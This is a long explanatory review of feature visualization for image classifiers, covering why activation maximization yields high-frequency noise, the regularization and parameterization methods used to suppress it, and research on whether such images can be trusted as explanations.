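# Feature visualization, the noise it produces, and how far its images can be trusted

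## How a neuron is visualized, and why the plain method produces noise

To study a neural network that processes images, researchers can use feature visualization, which generates an image that makes one part of the trained network respond as strongly as possible. The image is a clue to what that part detects. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) compares the method to a 1950s experiment in which Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for bars of light at certain angles. The search is far easier in an artificial network, because software can calculate how each pixel affects the response.

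The plain method tends to produce images full of fine-grained noise, which strongly activate the chosen part of the network but mean nothing to a person. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), an article in the online journal Distill, described the problem and a set of remedies that researchers still use.

### Classifiers, units and gradients

A convolutional image classifier takes in a picture and scores each category on a fixed list. Each pixel is three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels (a common input size) is 150,528 numbers. The network processes these numbers in layers. In a convolutional layer, filters, which are small grids of numbers called weights, slide across the picture. At each position, the layer multiplies a filter's weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. The results from each filter form a map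 called a channel. Later layers do the same to the channels of earlier ones, and some layers also shrink the maps. Training adjusts the weights on labelled photographs until the right categories score highest. GoogLeNet, the classifier in the 2017 article, was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of such photographs.

A unit is the part of the network that the researcher wants to visualize, usually one channel or one output class. Its activation is the number it outputs for a given image. The gradient of the activation with respect to the image is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each input, each giving the rate at which the activation would rise if that input rose slightly. Software computes the gradient by working backwards through the layers from the unit to the pixels. Training uses much the same calculation, but it changes the weights and keeps the image fixed.

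### Activation maximization

Write f(x) for the activation that an image x produces. Activation maximization is the search for the image with the highest activation:

x* = argmax f(x)

Nobody can try every possible image, so in practice the computer starts from random noise and climbs. At each step it calculates the gradient and moves every input a little in the direction that raises the activation:

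x ← x + η · ∂f(x)/∂x

Here η is the step size, or learning rate. If the gradient for one pixel's red value is 2 and η is 0.01, that value goes up by 0.02. The computer repeats this until the activation passes some threshold or it has taken a set number of steps (2,560 for most of the images in the 2017 article). The process can end at a local maximum, so the final image may not be the one with the highest possible activation.

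Olah and colleagues list several choices for f, among them a single neuron (one channel at one position in the image), a whole channel (the same filter at all positions), and the score of an output class. They used the channel objective for most of their images. For classes, they recommend the raw score, before the final softmax operation turns all the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The standard explanation is that the easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the other classes less likely, which can leave the class of interest barely visible in the image. Olah and colleagues also consider that the softmax may be harder to optimize through, and they do not settle the question.

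### What the plain method gives

When Olah and colleagues optimized an image without constraining how it could look, they got mostly high-frequency noise, patterns that change sharply from one pixel to the next, as in a very fine checkerboard. The network still responded strongly to the image. Carefully tuning the learning rate did not remove the noise. After a long enough optimization, some of what the neuron actually detects tended to appear, but the noise still dominated.

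The evidence for this is a set of enlarged images. The article does not measure how much of each image lies in the high frequencies, or count how many of GoogLeNet's units behave this way. Readers therefore have to take it partly on trust that the examples are typical, though earlier work makes that fairly easy to believe.

The noise was well known by 2017. Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced activation maximization in 2009, with very little regularization (any penalty or constraint that steers the result towards natural images). In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network responds to them very differently from a person. In one case, a network classified a slightly changed picture of a school bus as an ostrich. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune produced unrecognizable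 images that networks classified with high confidence, and showed that such images could be found even without the gradient. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) described the products of unconstrained optimization as collections of "hacks": extreme pixel values, structured high-frequency patterns, and common motifs repeated without any overall structure.

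Olah and colleagues wrote that the noise seems closely related to adversarial examples. According to the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, a climb that starts from a real photograph easily arrives at an adversarial example, an image that still looks like the photograph but gets a different label, while one that starts from random noise often arrives at a "rubbish" example. In their illustration, a climb from a random image towards the "bell pepper" output of a classifier called CaffeNet produces a high-frequency texture that the network classifies as a bell pepper but no person would.

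### Why the noise forms

Olah and colleagues said they did not fully understand what causes the noise, but they thought an important part of it came from the layers that shrink the image inside the network. These layers are either strided convolutions, which move the filter two or more pixels at a time instead of one, or pooling layers, which replace each small block of values with a single number.

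*Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of how stride affects the gradient. The image is 16 by 16 pixels, all equal to 1, and the filter has 2 by 2 weights, three equal to 1 and the last equal to −1. With a stride of 2, the filter's positions cover the image without overlapping, so each pixel is multiplied by only one weight. The gradient of the summed outputs is therefore 1 for three pixels in every block of four and −1 for the fourth. A step of gradient ascent would brighten the three and darken the fourth. With a stride of 1, each pixel away from the border would be multiplied by all four weights in turn, so its gradient would be 2.

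In real networks, the gradient can be spread even more unevenly. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points to layers in the common ResNet classifiers whose filter is one pixel wide and moves with a stride of 2, so only a quarter of the layer's inputs receive any gradient. More generally, strided convolutions produce uneven gradients because the backward calculation through them is a transposed convolution, as *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) explains. Networks that generate images use transposed convolutions to enlarge them, and *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) had already attributed the checkerboards in generated pictures to this operation. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each block, has a similar effect because the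 whole gradient goes to the pixel that held that value and its neighbours get none.

The link to adversarial examples suggests another cause. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that many tiny changes can add up to a large one. For example, a unit might multiply each input by a weight and sum the results. If every input shifts by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the output rises by ε × m × n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute weight. An image of 224 × 224 × 3 inputs has n = 150,528, so with m = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the output rises by about 15. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.01 is less than three of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, which hardly anyone would notice.

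The output moves this far because every shift pushes it in the same direction. If every weight has the same size and the shifts go up or down at random, they mostly cancel, and the output typically moves by about 0.04, some 390 times less. Gradient ascent automatically finds the helpful direction for every input. The pattern it finds need not resemble anything. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the most damaging pattern of shifts had no recognizable connection with either digit. Adding that pattern, with a much larger ε of 0.25, raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

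This argument explains why meaningless patterns can be so effective, but it does not by itself explain why they are so fine-grained, since the helpful pattern for some set of weights could be smooth. Yosinski and colleagues offered a tentative hypothesis. Natural images contain more energy in coarse structure than in fine detail. In the first layer of the networks they studied, the five edge filters with the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90, against 5.4 for the five with the highest. To use both, the next layer may need larger weights on the weakly activated, fine-detail filters. Those larger weights would then amplify the fine detail in the gradient as it passes back to the pixels. The researchers asked for more study before anyone drew a firm conclusion.

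### Tests of the explanations

The most direct test of the shrinking layers came later, in *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023). The paper studied saliency maps, which use the gradient to show which pixels of a photograph matter to a network's decision. It measured the gradient's high-frequency content at each layer of two standard classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, and found a jump at each max-pooling step. Replacing max pooling with average pooling clearly reduced the high-frequency content. So did a pooling stride of 1 in VGG16, although going from a stride of 2 to 4 made little difference. Untrained networks showed much the same profile as trained ones, so this part of the noise comes from the architecture and depends little on what the network has learned.

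Muzellec and colleagues also filtered the high frequencies out of the gradient and checked how well the remainder predicted the network's output on slightly altered images. The error stayed close to that of the full gradient, and well below that of a gradient with its values shuffled or set to zero. They conclude that the high frequencies carry little information. (Whether the noise is nonetheless a true part of what a network responds to is a separate dispute, which comes up later.)

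To reduce the noise at its source, Herdt and colleagues replaced all but the first of the strided convolutions in trained classifiers with a smoother way of shrinking the maps, and trained the replacements to match the originals. The saliency maps became measurably less noisy, while the accuracy of a ResNet50 on ImageNet fell only from 76.15% to 76.05%. Together, the two papers are good evidence that shrinking layers put a checkerboard pattern into the gradient. But both studied single gradients on real images. Activation maximization adds up thousands of gradients on an image that soon stops resembling a photograph, so the claim that noisy gradients cause the noise in visualizations is still an inference, though a natural one.

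The argument from small changes has held up less well. In its simplest form, it assumes that a network behaves almost linearly between an image and its adversarial version. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested this assumption on small networks for handwritten digits and tiny photographs. Such networks consist of many linear pieces, and the paper presents a way to find every piece that a straight line passes through. The line to the adversarial image crossed many pieces, typically more than a line of the same length in a random direction. The gradient changed so much along the line that its value at the starting image was a poor guide to the rest.

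That result is evidence against near-linearity as a full explanation of adversarial examples. It is weaker evidence against the explanation of noise in feature visualization, because activation maximization recalculates the gradient after every step. Many small contributions can still add up within each step, though nobody seems to have measured how much of the final noise this accounts for.

### The noise in recent work

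Researchers still see the same patterns when they apply the method to new targets. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) studies concept vectors, which are combinations of many neurons meant to represent an idea such as "car" or "horse". It reports that plain activation maximization of these vectors in a ResNet50 often produces high-frequency artifacts like those in adversarial examples, and it uses the 2017 article's random image transformations to suppress them. The paper mentions this only in passing and gives no figures, but it extends the observation from single neurons to combinations of them.

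In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimized still images to raise the activity that TRIBE v2 predicts for seven brain regions. TRIBE v2 is a model that predicts how the human cortex responds to video. For the fusiform face area, which responds preferentially to faces, their image reached a predicted activation of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for the one photograph of a face they tried. They had constrained these images in several ways, including restricting them to shades of grey. When they allowed colour, the activation rose only to 0.343, and a layer of high-frequency texture appeared on top of the face. The visual network beneath TRIBE v2 is a vision transformer, which lacks the max-pooling layers that Muzellec and colleagues blamed for the noise, so max-pooling is unlikely to be the only cause.

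Activation was also a weak guide to readability. Across repeated runs for the face area, the cleanest face was not the image with the highest activation, though the authors judged this by eye and from only a handful of runs. They advise choosing a representative image by inspecting several runs rather than picking the one with the highest activation.

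## The case for regularized images

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert treated the noise as an obstacle. Its patterns do not occur in real life, so they are of little help in understanding how a network handles real pictures. The researchers wanted to remove the noise while keeping what they saw as the main advantage of optimization, which is that it can separate the causes of a response from things that merely accompany them.

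### Causes and correlations

An alternative to optimization is to run a dataset through the network and look at the natural exemplars, the real images that activate the unit most strongly. These show what the unit responds to in practice, but every photograph contains many things, so it can be unclear which of them the unit detects. *Feature Visualization* gives three examples from one layer of GoogLeNet, where the photographs suggest baseballs, animal faces and clouds, and the optimized images suggest stripes, snouts and fluffiness. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, a later study of the same network under its other name, describes a unit that correlates best with cats but appears to detect whiskers that point left.

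An optimized image avoids this problem, at least in principle. Optimization adds only what raises the activation, so a baseball cannot appear just because stripes and baseballs often share a photograph. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made the strongest form of this claim in *Zoom In*, for units that respond to curves. Optimizing for these units reliably produces curves, and they regard the link as causal because the optimization added everything in the image to raise the activation.

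They also checked that the photographs that activated the units most strongly contained curves at the expected angle, tested the units on artificial curves, and rotated photographs to see the response fade in one unit and rise in the next. Finally, they worked out the detection method from the network's weights and rebuilt it by hand. They consider optimized images and natural exemplars complementary, because the exemplars can reveal a second kind of stimulus that the optimization missed.

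However, the causal argument applies equally to the noise, which is also in the image because it raised the activation. Preferring the curve to the checkerboard requires the further premise that the causes worth knowing about are those that appear in real images. Acting on that premise means steering the optimization toward such images, and anything the steering adds is there for some reason other than its effect on the unit.

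### Between noise and photographs

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert placed the available methods on a spectrum from no regularization to very strong regularization. An unconstrained search, at one end, finds adversarial patterns, while a search restricted to the photographs in a dataset, at the other, gives perfectly realistic images with all their misleading correlations. They sorted the methods in between into three families: frequency penalties, transformation robustness and learned priors.

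Frequency penalties attack the noise directly. One common penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. For one colour channel, with i and j as the row and column, it is

TV(x) = Σ √((x[i+1, j] − x[i, j])² + (x[i, j+1] − x[i, j])²)

The optimizer then maximizes the activation minus a multiple of this sum. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a checkerboard that alternates between 0 and 1 at every pixel has a total variation of about 70,000, while a single straight edge from top to bottom has one of about 220. The penalty therefore falls mostly on noise, but it also discourages fur, feathers and fine stripes, which consist of many edges.

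Another option is to blur the image slightly at every step. An image can be described as a sum of waves, called Fourier components, and a component's frequency is the number of cycles of light and dark it makes across the image. Blurring shrinks every component a little, and high-frequency components the most. If each step leaves 90% of a high-frequency component, only about half a percent remains after 50 steps unless the gradient keeps restoring it. Blurring at every step is equivalent to penalizing the square of each component's size, with a heavier penalty at higher frequencies. It softens real edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter does somewhat better because it averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar colour, which preserves sharp edges.

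Transformation robustness works differently. Before each step, the software shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount, so that the optimizer in effect maximizes the average activation over many slightly altered copies:

x* = argmax E[f(τ(x))]

where τ is a random transformation and E denotes the average. *Feature Visualization* reports that even small transformations are very effective, especially together with a frequency penalty. A likely reason is that fine patterns depend on exact alignment. If a checkerboard moves sideways by one pixel, its light squares land where the dark ones were, so a pattern that raised the activation before the shift may lower it afterwards. A snout that moves by one pixel is still a snout.

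Both of these families use simple, hand-written rules. A learned prior replaces the rules with a model of what real images look like. For example, a researcher can take a generator, a network trained to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic picture, and optimize the list instead of the pixels. Other researchers have used a model that supplies the gradient of an image's probability, or penalized differences between patches of the image and the nearest patches in a collection of photographs.

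Learned priors give the most photorealistic results, but it can be hard to tell what came from the network and what from the prior. If the image for a unit shows a whole dog, the unit may respond to dogs, or it may respond to fur and the generator never learned to draw fur without a dog. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, go further and call it impossible to separate the two. The correlations that optimization was supposed to avoid can return through the generator's training data.

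### The decorrelated parameterization

The most important technical contribution of the 2017 article grew out of earlier work that modified the gradient instead of the image. Audun Øygard blurred the gradient in 2015, and Mordvintsev evened out its frequencies in 2016. These methods still let fine detail build up, but only where the gradient consistently reinforced it. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert recognized this as preconditioning, a standard optimization technique that keeps the same objective but optimizes it in different coordinates.

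The coordinates they chose remove the correlations found in natural images. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, and so do the red, green and blue values of a single pixel. The decorrelated parameterization builds the image in stages:

1. The software stores a number z for each Fourier component, and starts with small random values. (Strictly, z is a complex number, which encodes both the strength of the wave and its position.)
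2. It multiplies each z by a scale that falls with frequency. In photographs the strength of a component falls roughly as 1/k, so scaling by 1/k means that typical photographs would have about equal energy at every frequency when described by z.
3. An inverse Fourier transform adds up the waves to give three values at each pixel.
4. A 3 by 3 matrix mixes these three values into red, green and blue.
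5. A squashing function keeps the results within the range of valid colours.

The matrix in the fourth stage comes from measured colours. If C is the table of variances and covariances of red, green and blue across the training photographs, a Cholesky decomposition finds a triangular matrix L such that L times its transpose equals C. With only red and green, each with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, L has the rows (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.44). Raising the first stored value by 1 raises red by 1 and green by 0.9, as a change of brightness would. Raising the second changes green alone, and by less than half as much. Ordinary changes of brightness thus become easy for the optimizer, and garish shifts between colours become slow. (As a programmer noticed in the forum thread *how to calculate correlation of colours in a dataset*, the released code uses a matrix from a different decomposition. Any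 matrix whose product with its own transpose is C removes the correlation.)

None of this rules out any image. Every picture that pixels can describe also has a description in the new coordinates, and the network's activation for it is the same. The peaks of the landscape therefore stay where they were, but the route changes. Let c be the strength of a component in the actual image, so that c = z/k, and let g be the gradient of the activation with respect to c. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is g/k. A step of plain gradient ascent changes z by ηg/k, and therefore changes c by

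ηg/k²

If two components have equal gradients in the image, the one at frequency 64 moves 1/64², or 1/4,096, as far per step as the one at frequency 1. After 2,560 such steps, it would have moved less than the coarse component moves in one.

The published images used Adam, an optimizer that roughly divides each gradient by its own recent size, so each z moves by about η per step whether its gradient is large or small. This cancels one of the two factors of k, so the component at frequency 64 moves about 1/64 as far per step as the one at frequency 1. Fine detail still forms slowly, but in 2,560 steps the component at frequency 64 could move about as far as the one at frequency 1 moves in 40.

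Users can choose the strength of the scaling. Lucent, a version of the visualization software for the PyTorch library, uses 1/k by default. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) tried four exponents for 1/k, from 0.4 to 1.6, to control how coarse or fine the images looked. At frequency 64, an exponent of 0.4 gives a scale of about 1/5, and an exponent of 1.6 gives about 1/776. The paper combined these exponents with four sizes of shift and three random starts to make 48 images of each feature. A reader who sees only one of these images cannot tell how much of its texture comes from the network and how much comes from the exponent.

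### The 2017 recipe

Most images in *Feature Visualization* came from 2,560 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.05 in the decorrelated coordinates. At each step the software applied the following transformations in order:

- pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artifacts at the edges
- shift it by up to 16 pixels
- scale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05, chosen at random
- rotate it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5
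- shift it again, by up to 8 pixels
- crop the padding

The researchers thought that the decorrelated coordinates produced much better images, and produced them faster. They also admitted that a fair comparison was hard, because different methods may need different settings, such as the learning rate. The evidence is again a set of side-by-side pictures.

They also could not tell whether the decorrelated coordinates only speed up the search or also regularize it. If the coordinates only save time, plain gradient ascent would reach the same image given enough steps. Ordinary optimization did keep improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that it had not finished. But the decorrelated coordinates seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns even with every other regularizer switched off.

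The second possibility is plausible even though the objective stays the same. Each peak in a landscape has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to it, and new coordinates can enlarge one basin at the expense of another. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018), a follow-up article, illustrates this with two numbers, x and y, each adjusted to minimize (z² − 1)², which has minima at 1 and −1. If they start at x = 0.5 and y = −0.1 and are adjusted separately, x goes to 1 and y goes to −1. If each is instead the sum of a private part and a part that both share, the steeper slope at x pushes the shared part upwards, which carries y past zero, and both finish at 1 even though the minima haven't moved.

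More recent evidence also suggests that the route a search takes affects where it ends. When Bladon and Bent optimized images for the face area in their model of the brain, they compared a search at full resolution with one that started at 64 by 64 pixels and moved up to 128 and then 256. Both searches could reach any full-size image. Starting small raised the face area's predicted activation from 3.59 to 13.33 times the average of the other regions. The comparison covers only one region in one model, and it changed the resolution rather than the scaling of frequencies, but the result is hard to explain if a search always ends in the same place.

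The distinction may matter less in practice, because every optimization run stops after a finite number of steps. A component that has barely moved by then is missing from the image, even if the optimizer would eventually have added it.

### Several images for one unit

A clean image can still mislead if it shows only one of the things that activate a unit. Natural exemplars from a dataset offer more variety, including some that activate the unit only moderately. To get variety from optimization, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimized several images at once and added a diversity term that rewards differences between the images.

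Their version borrows from style transfer, a technique for redrawing one picture in the style of another. For each image they compute a Gram matrix G, whose entry for channels i and j is the product of the two channels' activations, summed over all positions. A large entry means that the two channels tend to respond in the same places. The matrix thus records which textures and shapes occur together, and ignores where they occur. The diversity term is the negative of the cosine similarity between these matrices, summed over all pairs of images a and b:

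−Σ (Gₐ · G_b) / (‖Gₐ‖ ‖G_b‖)

Unit 143 in GoogLeNet's layer mixed4a shows how the diversity term can correct a first impression. The ordinary optimized image contained eyes and downward-curving edges, so a viewer might have concluded that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, but all of them contained fur. This suggested that the unit detects fur, which natural exemplars broadly confirmed. One exemplar was a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit.

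The spoon is good evidence for the method, because the fur explanation can account for it and the dog's head explanation cannot. But the diversity term can also introduce unrelated objects, such as eyes, or make the images differ in unnatural ways. For a unit that responds to balls, the method does not neatly separate footballs, golf balls and tennis balls into different images.

Some units have no single theme, so any one image of such a unit is incomplete, however clean it is. Diverse images for unit 55 of the layer mixed4e showed cats, foxes and cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues describe the same unit as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and they see no subtle property that these share.

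### Fixing the magnitudes

The 2017 recipe worked well on the networks of its time but less well on later ones. Fel and colleagues used its parameterization with a vision transformer to produce ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then averaged the images' frequency content. The images had far more energy at high frequencies than photographs do, which the researchers had not seen with older networks such as VGG. They suspect that scaling down the high frequencies is not enough for very deep models, and that noise eventually appears no matter how many random transformations one applies.

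Their alternative, Magnitude Constrained Optimization or MACO, removes the optimizer's control over frequency content altogether. Each Fourier component has a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which sets the position of its peaks and troughs. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet and optimizes only the phases:

x* = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ*))

Here F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform. The choice is based on experiments in which people recognized objects mainly by phase. The fixed magnitudes limit fine detail to the amount in an average photograph, so an image can no longer fill up with fine checkerboards. The method also halves the number of values to optimize and needs only two random alterations: a crop that keeps about a quarter of the image on average, and a little added noise. Fel and colleagues ran it for 256 steps, a tenth of the number used in 2017. They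 also averaged the gradients from all the steps to find the areas that mattered most, and made the rest of the image transparent.

The comparison used 500 images per method on three recent networks. MACO's images were closer to real photographs of the intended class on both measures of realism, partly because MACO takes its frequency content from photographs. A more independent test was whether six other classifiers recognized the intended class. For images made from a ResNetV2, their accuracy was between 82% and 97% with MACO, against 20% to 64% with the 2017 method. This shows that the images contain things many networks associate with the class. However, an image would not score higher on this test for revealing a quirk of the one network under study, which is sometimes what a researcher most wants to find.

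Making the images more realistic also reduced activation. On the transformer FlexiViT, MACO's images reached an average class score of 5.12. Without the transparency, the crop and the noise, the score rose to 11.7, but the images were much further from natural photographs. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation, and that an image may have to depart from the frequencies of natural photographs to expose a feature the network should not be using. MACO does not use a generator, but its magnitudes are still a prior learned from data, though a much weaker one than a generator.

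Some researchers have adopted MACO. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses it to picture the neurons behind a classifier's decision. *VITAL* (2025) departs further from the 2017 approach by matching the network's internal responses to real images instead of maximizing activation. But the older remedies are still in use. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) combines random shifts, rotations and rescalings with total variation to visualize features inside image-generating diffusion models.

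*SALVE* (Flovik, December 2025) combined penalties on total variation and on large pixel values with 16 pixels of padding, shifts of 8 pixels, and random scaling and rotation. It visualized features that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, had extracted from a ResNet-18 classifier. One image developed from noise into vague circles and then into the dimpled texture of a golf ball. Flovik also tested what such features do by editing the classifier's weights. Suppressing the main feature for churches cut accuracy on photographs of churches to near zero and left the other classes almost unaffected. This is causal evidence about the feature, and it does not depend on how anyone interprets the image.

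## The case that the images can mislead

Methods for reducing noise assume that the high-frequency patterns are an obstacle to understanding the network. That assumption is safe only if the patterns have little to do with how the network processes photographs, and some evidence suggests otherwise. Even a clean image may mislead, because it shows only one input at which the unit's activation peaks, and the network may process that input quite differently from a photograph.

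### Whether the noise is real

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples exploit patterns that do help a classifier. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, so that the sign of f(x) tends to match the class. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the worst possible small change to every image. Suppose a faint texture gives an average of 0.1, and an imperceptible change can shift f by 0.3. The texture helps on ordinary photographs, but an adversary can lower the average to −0.2. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network can learn to rely on such a texture as readily as on a dog's ears.

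To test this, they built a training set that looks mislabelled. They altered each photograph imperceptibly until a trained classifier assigned it to a different, randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. A picture that plainly shows a dog might therefore be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these pictures correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary photographs in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, and 87.9% in a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. Training on the original data gave 95.3% and 96.6%. The imperceptible changes must have contained something that also helps to recognize real cats.

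Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that the changes might also contain faint traces of robust features, and calculated that these could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in one experiment. However, Ilyas and colleagues had also run a version that guards against this by moving every class to a fixed target, for example all dogs to "cat", so that a network relying on the visible content would consistently give the wrong answer. The new networks still scored 43.7% and 64.4%.

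Ilyas and colleagues concluded that priors in visualization hide features that an ordinary network uses. In their view, no explanation of a network can be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as the network relies on such features.

Not every adversarial example works this way. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for changes that fool one network while ten others still give the right answer. These changes fooled the original network 98.6% of the time. They fooled a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for changes made by the standard method. A new network trained on images with these changes learned almost nothing about real photographs, scoring 2.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 23.7% with the standard method. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features.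 *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and describes "adversarial bugs" as blind spots of one particular set of weights.

Removing a bug from a visualization loses little, because the bug activates the unit but plays no part in how the network handles photographs. Removing a useful texture, however, hides part of what the network relies on. Plain activation maximization follows the gradient much as the standard attack does, so its noise probably contains both. The proportions are unknown, because these experiments made imperceptible changes to photographs, whereas activation maximization usually starts from random noise and takes hundreds or thousands of steps.

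Evidence about high frequencies is mixed. Muzellec and colleagues filtered them out of the gradient and could still predict the network's output about as well as before. But Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer trained networks to classify images from their high-frequency content alone. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues welcomed that result as a complement to their own in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). Still, a network that can learn from fine detail when it has nothing else may not depend on it when it has the whole photograph. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) takes a middle position, arguing that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless by themselves but are entangled with meaningful ones. In that case, a regularized image might show the meaningful part and lose only the fine-grained part.

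### Networks that need no added prior

If fragile features cause the noise, a network that cannot rely on them should give clean images without any help. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tried this with adversarial training, in which a network learns from photographs that an adversary has altered to mislead it. The training minimizes

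E[ max L(x + δ, y) ]

where L measures the error on image x with label y, the maximum covers every alteration δ up to a size ε, and E is the average over the training data. A feature that such an alteration can reverse is then of little use to the network.

Researchers searched for images that maximized single units in the layer just before the class scores, without regularization. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, this gave recognizable patterns, such as stripes. Each unit produced the same pattern whether the search began from noise or from a photograph, and the pattern also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. An ordinary ResNet-50 gave images that looked meaningless and often resembled the starting point. Even when random shifts and rotations were added as regularization, VGG16, the ordinary network whose images the researchers thought looked best, gave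 much less recognizable images than the adversarially trained network.

The robust and the ordinary ResNet-50 have the same architecture, including the same shrinking layers, so those layers cannot be the whole cause of the noise. What the network has learned also matters. The robust network has learned different features, under the assumption that small changes to a picture should not matter. In effect, the prior is applied during training instead of during visualization. The result therefore does not show that an ordinary network has the same clean features underneath its noise.

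Another of their experiments suggests that the ordinary network's features really are different. Engstrom and colleagues altered one photograph until the ordinary network's activations in that layer nearly matched those for an unrelated photograph, yet the altered picture still looked like the original. In the robust network, they could not get a close match without changes far larger than any in its training. The ordinary network's units can therefore take nearly the same values for pictures that look nothing alike, which a viewer would not expect from a clean image of a unit.

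### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) proved in *Don't trust your eyes* that the image guarantees very little about the unit's response to other inputs, even if the noise is harmless and the image does show the input with the highest activation.

In the theorem, a unit is a function f with activations between 0 and 1. A user knows which inputs produce the lowest and highest activations, and the activation at each, and applies some rule to predict f(x) for other inputs. A user who always guesses the midpoint of those two activations is never wrong by more than half the range, and the theorem shows that no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit and any rule, some function of the same kind has exactly the same minimum and maximum, but the rule's prediction for it is wrong by at least half the range at some input. This holds for neural networks in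 general, and even for functions that never fall as the input rises. A companion theorem shows that the user cannot even be sure whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

An example with one input, x, between 0 and 1 shows why. Function A rises from 0 to only 0.01 as x goes from 0 to 0.99, then rises steeply to 1. Function B rises steeply from 0 to 0.99 by x = 0.01, then slowly to 1. Both have their minimum at x = 0 and their maximum at x = 1, so their visualizations are identical. But at x = 0.5, A is about 0.005 and B is about 0.995. A guess of 0.5 for this value is off by about 0.495 for both functions, and any other guess is further off for one of them. A unit that behaved like A would respond to almost nothing except its own visualization, while one that behaved like B would respond to almost everything.

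The theorem concerns the worst case and does not show how often trained networks contain units as awkward as A and B. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open, though they note that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. They also found early signs that simpler units are easier to understand. Across 84 units, people made better use of the visualizations when the gradient changed direction less over the first steps of the climb (a rank correlation of −0.36 between the change of angle and people's scores). A second measure of simplicity showed no such relationship.

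The proof also covers only one minimum and one maximum. In the example, a single input chosen at random would almost always distinguish A from B, because they are far apart for 98% of inputs. Photographs with a range of activations can similarly help show how a real unit behaves, and *Feature Visualization* had already described this range as a big advantage of dataset examples. A set of diverse optimized images helps less, because all of them are near peaks. Geirhos and colleagues state, without a full proof, that their result extends to several maxima and to the photographs with the highest activations. This is plausible, because two functions can agree at ten peaks and differ everywhere else.

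For one type of unit, far simpler than real ones, regularization makes the image more informative, as Geirhos and colleagues mention in passing. Take a unit that computes 0.9a + 0.03b from two pixels a and b, each between 0 and 1. Without regularization, the best image has a = b = 1, which shows only that both weights are positive. If the optimizer also subtracts a penalty of 0.6(a² + b²), the best image has a = 0.75 and b = 0.025. These values have the same 30-to-1 ratio as the weights, so the image also shows the weights' relative size.

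### Comparing the images with photographs

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who can alter a network can make its visualizations show unrelated images while barely changing how it handles photographs. They therefore advise against using visualizations to audit a network that somebody else trained. They also designed a sanity check for networks that nobody has tampered with. If the image for the "cat" unit shows what the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate much the same units throughout the network as a photograph of a cat does.

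They took ten random classes in Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet) and made ten visualizations of each class's output unit with the 2017 method. For each layer, they compared the activations from pairs of images by Spearman correlation, which ranks the values for each image from lowest to highest and measures how well the two rankings agree. They then put the results on a scale:

score = (v − d) / (s − d)

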